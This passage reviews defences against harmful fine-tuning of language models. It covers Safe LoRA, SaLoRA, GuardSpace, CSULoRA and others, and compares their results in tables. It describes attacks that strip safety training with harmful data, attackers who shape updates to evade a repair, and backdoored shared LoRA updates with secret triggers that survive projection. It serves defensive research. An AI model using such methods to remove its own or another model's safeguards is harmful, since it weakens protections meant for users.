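If Safe LoRA works by partly undoing the fine-tuning, then shrinking the updates without projecting them should work about as well. Lee and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained rank-16 updates on 100 harmful examples in two ways, one adapting only the attention matrices for three passes through the data and the other adapting all seven weight matrices in each layer for five. They then corrected the updates with a close relative of Safe LoRA's fast operator:

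C = VVᵀ / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is V's largest singular value. Safe LoRA divides by ‖V‖_F instead. At any threshold, both operators replace the same updates, and their replacements for each update point in the same direction and differ only in size.

For comparison, the team shrank each update to the norm it would have after projection, without changing its direction. They also tried projecting onto a random subspace unrelated to V. The table shows how often the model coherently refused 50 harmful requests, as a range over three training runs. Before the attacks, it refused 92 to 96% of harmful requests.

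| Repair | Share of norm left | Refusals, all matrices | Refusals, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection, τ = 0.5 | 28–79% | 0–4% | 0% |
| Projection, τ = 0.7 | 17–31% | 52–80% | 6–12% |
| Projection, τ = 1 | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Shrinking to the same norm as τ = 1 | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% |

At the released code's default threshold of 0.5, projection restored almost no refusals. It worked well against both attacks only when it replaced every update, which reduced the updates to 8 to 17% of their original norm. Shrinking the updates by the same amount without changing their direction raised refusal rates to between 28 and 78%, so a large part of the repair comes from the smaller size alone. Projecting every update raised the rates to between 80 and 96%, so the change of direction also helped.

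This doesn't prove that V points towards safety. Projection turns an update as well as shrinking it, so it keeps less of the original update than shrinking alone does. For example, if the similarity score is 0.5, the projected update extends only half as far in the original direction as the shrunken update of the same length. Turning the updates some other way might therefore have worked too.

Projecting onto a random subspace doesn't settle this, because it left 42 to 46% of the updates' norm and may have failed only because the updates were still too large. A fairer control would shrink the randomly projected updates to the same 8 to 17%.

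Lee and colleagues also ran a true projection onto V's column space, at thresholds of 0.35 and 1, but they don't report the results, which would have been a useful check on the exact projector's puzzling success in the original paper. The training data in this test was all harmful, so it can't measure how much of a useful skill would survive when only 8 to 17% of an update's norm is left.

The team also tested two attackers who shaped their updates to defeat a different repair, which deletes an update's strongest directions. Against them, shrinking did as well as projecting every update, with refusal rates of 94 to 98% against one attacker and 92 to 94% against the other. Both attackers' updates were less than half the size of those from the ordinary attack on all the matrices, which may be why shrinking was enough. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how Safe LoRA works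 might get round it, but neither team tested such an attack.

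## How do other defences differ, and do they do better?

Several newer defences have beaten Safe LoRA in published tests, but their developers ran most of those tests. The defences also require different things from the user, so some users may not be able to apply the one with the best scores.

Comparing results across papers is hard. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 defences from the previous year and found that the developers of more than 60% of them had used a combination of datasets that nobody else did. Even similar data can give very different results. Vaccine left attack success rates above 80% in Hsu and colleagues' tests, but between 7% and 56% on four models in *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which mixed summaries and harmful examples in the same proportions.

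### Before fine-tuning

Vaccine, Booster and tamper-resistant training change the safety training so that later fine-tuning does less damage. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal states while it learns to refuse, so it learns to refuse despite such disturbances. Booster simulates a small step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to reduce that step's effect. Tamper-resistant training simulates longer attacks and trains the model to stay safe after them. All three require harmful requests as training data and control over a round of safety training, so they mainly suit companies that release models or run fine-tuning services.

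Only a defence already built into the weights could work against someone who has them, because the attacker can't leave it out. Tamper-resistant training is meant for such attackers, while Vaccine and Booster are mainly for fine-tuning services.

The results so far are not encouraging. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data in *SafeTune*, a library of defences from the company Lexsi Labs. Tamper-resistant training was one of seven methods that barely beat having no defence, with refusal rates of 22% or less. Hossain and colleagues found that Vaccine helped a little when 5% of the data was harmful, but not when 30% was. At 30% on Alpaca, the attack success rate was 38.5% with or without Vaccine. They list Safe LoRA among the methods in their experiments, but discuss results only for ordinary LoRA, Vaccine and a method called Lisa.

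### During fine-tuning

Other defences work during fine-tuning, so whoever runs the training has to apply them. They suit a careful user, or a provider whose customers may be hostile. They can't repair an already trained LoRA update from a public hub, and an attacker who trains the model privately won't use them.

The simplest defences, SafeInstr and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, mix safety examples into the user's fine-tuning data. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment also attaches a secret prompt to those examples, and the provider has to add the same prompt to every request once the model is in use. Lisa alternates between training on the user's data and on safety data, and limits how far the weights can drift in each phase.

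SaLoRA changes where the defence looks for safety. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, use the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of the difference between two sets of weights. They run about 300 harmful requests with safe answers through the aligned model and record what each adapted matrix outputs. The 32 strongest output directions become the columns of a matrix U, which gives a fixed safety module S:

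S = I − UUᵀ

Every change that training makes to the matrix passes through S, which removes whatever lies in those 32 directions:

ΔW = S(BA − B₀A₀)

B₀ and A₀ are the starting values of B and A. After training, the user can multiply S into B, so the finished model runs no slower.

SaLoRA does nearly the opposite of Safe LoRA, which turns updates towards the directions that the alignment matrix V changed most. SaLoRA keeps updates away from the directions that are most active when the model refuses, and it doesn't need a base model. However, it finds these directions without comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so the model may use some of the 32 directions for all text. Blocking them seems to make learning harder. Li, Si and colleagues had to pick starting values suited to the user's task, and without them SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on commonsense reasoning.

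In the SaLoRA paper's tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 23.7% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca at rank 16 with ordinary LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. For Mistral-7B the figures were 82.5%, 63.0% and 31.7%, compared with 47.8% before fine-tuning. But the choice of test requests favours SaLoRA, because they came from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that the team also used to build S.

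In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues, a different team, also tested SaLoRA on data that was 5% harmful. The attack success rate fell from 96% to 84% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 94% to 88% on Qwen3-4B. After fine-tuning on harmless data, both models refused at least 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and at least 95% with ordinary LoRA, so there was little damage to prevent. SaLoRA may well help with the side effects of ordinary data, but it does little to stop an attacker.

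*AsFT* (2025) uses Safe LoRA's alignment matrix, V, but applies the correction during training. It assumes that a model stays safe as long as its weights move within a narrow band around the direction from the base model to the aligned one, so it adds a training penalty that discourages movement out of that band. This should let the model look for another way to learn the task, whereas Safe LoRA can only remove part of what the model has already learned. Like Safe LoRA, AsFT requires both the base and aligned models, but the user must also control the training. AsFT relies on the same disputed assumption that V captures safety, and a penalty only on movement out of the band would also miss an update that leads straight back to the base model.

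GuardSpace works on the input side, which Safe LoRA's operator ignores. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, record the inputs X that reach each matrix when the model reads harmful prompts. They build a projection P onto the input directions that those prompts don't use, so that PX = 0, and train an update of the form BAP. For the recorded inputs, the update then has no effect:

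(W + BAP)X = WX

Whether this carries over to other harmful requests depends on how well the recorded ones represent them. About 200 to 300 prompts seemed enough, but with 120 the share of unsafe answers rose to 24.8%. GuardSpace also starts training from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts, but most of the protection comes from P. Removing P raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 52%.

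Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they fine-tuned on school maths problems with different amounts of harmful data mixed in. The table shows the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe, and the maths accuracy averaged over all the mixtures. Before fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 2.4% of the model's answers as unsafe, and the model got 13.8% of the maths problems right.

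| Defence | Unsafe, no harmful data | Unsafe, 5% harmful | Unsafe, 20% harmful | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 60.0% | 24.5% |
| SafeInstr | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% | 21.0% |
| Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 6.4% | 32.8% | 38.0% | 20.8% |
| Lisa (starting from the aligned model) | 14.4% | 16.0% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 22.8% | 40.8% | 23.8% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 20.8% | 24.3% |
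| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 25.9% |

Small differences in these results mean little, because the results must vary a lot between runs. With ordinary LoRA, 56% of answers were unsafe when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, but only 34% were unsafe when 15% of it was. With no harmful data, Safe LoRA had exactly the same safety and accuracy figures as ordinary LoRA, which suggests that it replaced no updates at the threshold the team used.

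On Qwen-2-7B, Safe LoRA had the opposite problem. Fine-tuning raised maths accuracy from 49.0% to 66.4%. Safe LoRA cut unsafe answers from 30.0% to 10.4%, but it also cut accuracy to 50.4%, losing nearly all of that gain. AsFT did better on both, with 7.2% unsafe answers and 63.4% accuracy. These results come from a team promoting a rival method, which is unlikely to favour AsFT. However, Seth and colleagues placed AsFT among the defences that barely beat having none, so it may not work as well on other models and data.

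Emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, may call for a different defence. Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent it during training, including penalising the model for drifting from its original predictions or internal states and mixing in ordinary instruction data. They also tested Safe LoRA in the first version of their paper and, in the later version, a method that steers the model's internal states during training. Mixing in data worked best overall when they chose examples that an aligned model predicted much better than a misaligned one.

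### After fine-tuning

Repairs made after fine-tuning suit careful users and providers, who can also apply them to LoRA updates that someone else trained.

SPLoRA, the method in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, deletes poorly aligned updates instead of projecting them. It needs only the base and aligned models. Ao and colleagues compare each update with its projection, using the textbook projection that in theory leaves square matrices unchanged. Their score is

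score = k(d − d̄)

where d is the distance between the update and its projection, d̄ is the average distance over all the updates in the model, and k is a scaling factor that is the same for all of them. Choosing the updates with the highest scores is therefore the same as choosing those with the largest distances. Large updates tend to have large distances whatever their direction, so SPLoRA may partly be deleting the biggest updates.

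In the team's own tests on summaries with harmful examples, SPLoRA did slightly better than Safe LoRA. SPLoRA's attack success rate was 6.92% against Safe LoRA's 8.57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 25.64% against 33.56% on Gemma-7B. Its summaries were also slightly better on both models. These results suggest that deleting updates can work about as well as projecting them.

Safe Delta and Antidote both require safety-related data. Safe Delta estimates how much the weight changes have reduced safety, then corrects them while trying to preserve the new skill. Antidote uses harmful examples to find the weights that matter most for harmful answers and sets them to zero.

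The survey by Li and colleagues compared Antidote with Safe LoRA on backdoored models, which behave normally until a request contains a secret trigger. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Antidote cut the attack success rate on requests with the trigger from 84% to 44%, while Safe LoRA cut it from 80% to 70%. But on the base version, Antidote raised the rate from 64% to 98% with the trigger and from 4% to 88% without it. Safe LoRA did not cause increases like these. The team used only 50 requests, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

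Li and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA on a malicious shared update. The attacker trains a backdoor into the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately after attention, and combines it with a useful update to the attention matrices. On Qwen3-4B the attack succeeded 90 to 91% of the time without Safe LoRA and 87 to 91% with it, so Safe LoRA isn't a reliable way to clean an update from a stranger. The survey suggests that safety training mostly affects attention, so the projection can't detect harmful changes elsewhere. That can't be the whole explanation, because Safe LoRA calculates a separate V for each matrix, including the feed-forward ones.

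### CSULoRA

CSULoRA needs the same two models as Safe LoRA, and no data or training. Instead of deciding whether to replace an update, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues split each one into four parts and shrink three of them. They take the strongest output and input directions of V, keeping enough to account for 95% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries). P_L is the projection onto those output directions and P_R is the projection onto those input directions. The four parts, or blocks, are:

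- **Both:** P_L ΔW P_R
- **Output only:** P_L ΔW (I − P_R)
- **Input only:** (I − P_L) ΔW P_R
- **Neither:** (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R)

The blocks add up to ΔW. CSULoRA then looks for a new update that stays close to the old one but has less energy in the last three blocks. For each of those blocks, it finds the matrix X that minimises

½‖X − ΔW_b‖² + ½λ_b‖X‖²

where ΔW_b is the original block and λ_b sets how strongly to penalise it. Setting the derivative to zero gives X = ΔW_b / (1 + λ_b), so the corrected update is

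ΔW* = ΔW_both + Σ ΔW_b / (1 + λ_b)

with the sum over the other three blocks. The penalty depends on how the block's energy E_b compares with the energy of the aligned block:

λ_b = E_b / (E_both + 0.05 E_total)

If 50% of an update's energy is in the aligned block and 11% is in "neither", λ for "neither" is 0.11 / (0.50 + 0.05) = 0.2, and the "neither" block keeps 83% of its size. If the aligned block has only 10% of the energy and "neither" has 60%, λ is 4 and the "neither" block keeps 20%. The 0.05 stops λ from going above 20, so no block shrinks to less than about 5% of its size. Because the new update can have up to twice the original rank, CSULoRA keeps only its strongest directions.

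The gradual rule spares the user from choosing a threshold, although the team still chose the 95% and the 0.05 in advance. Like Safe LoRA, CSULoRA fails to catch an update that directly reverses the strongest changes from safety training, because such an update falls in the aligned block and stays at full size.

In May 2026, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested CSULoRA on 20,000 training examples, of which 19,000 were instructions with explicit constraints on the answer and 1,000 (5%) were unsafe. Utility is the average score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows such constraints. The comparison also includes AlignGuard-LoRA, which limits safety-related drift with penalties during training, and RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model's weights.

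| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Llama-3.2-3B: utility | Gemma-3-4B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.69% | 73.57% | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96% | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| SPLoRA | 52.31% | 81.21% | 50.19% | 86.77% |
| SaLoRA | 40.58% | 81.59% | 54.62% | 85.00% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 71.54% | 81.77% | 49.23% | 84.39% |
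| RESTA | 5.19% | 66.47% | 6.54% | 63.57% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% | 1.35% | 85.78% |

CSULoRA was the only method that made both models safe and kept a useful part of what they had learned. On Llama, it kept about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and on Gemma, all of it. Safe LoRA did almost as well on Gemma but had no benefit on Llama.

However, the team was testing its own method and ran the others at fixed settings. The table gives Safe LoRA's results only at its default threshold of 0.5, which also did very little in Lee and colleagues' tests. Safe LoRA might have done much better on Llama with a higher threshold, though it would probably have lost some utility. SaLoRA had only 64 safety examples instead of about 300. The results also come from a single training run per model, and the team didn't check whether shrinking the updates evenly would have worked as well as shrinking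 them block by block.

Seth and colleagues, who compared methods without proposing one, got good results from task arithmetic, a simpler use of weight differences. It adds a multiple of a safety vector to the fine-tuned model, much as RESTA does. They made the vector by giving an instruction-tuned model extra training on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, so it should be more specific to safety than Safe LoRA's V. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on harmless code had cut its average refusal rate on seven tests from 78.1% to 13.6%, and task arithmetic raised it to 68.0%. Further training against harmful content raised the rate to 99.1%.

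A refusal rate above the original model's isn't necessarily an improvement, because this average doesn't include refusals of harmless requests. Task arithmetic can also make a model worse at following instructions. In the CSULoRA comparison, RESTA restored most refusals but left both models worse at this than they were before fine-tuning.
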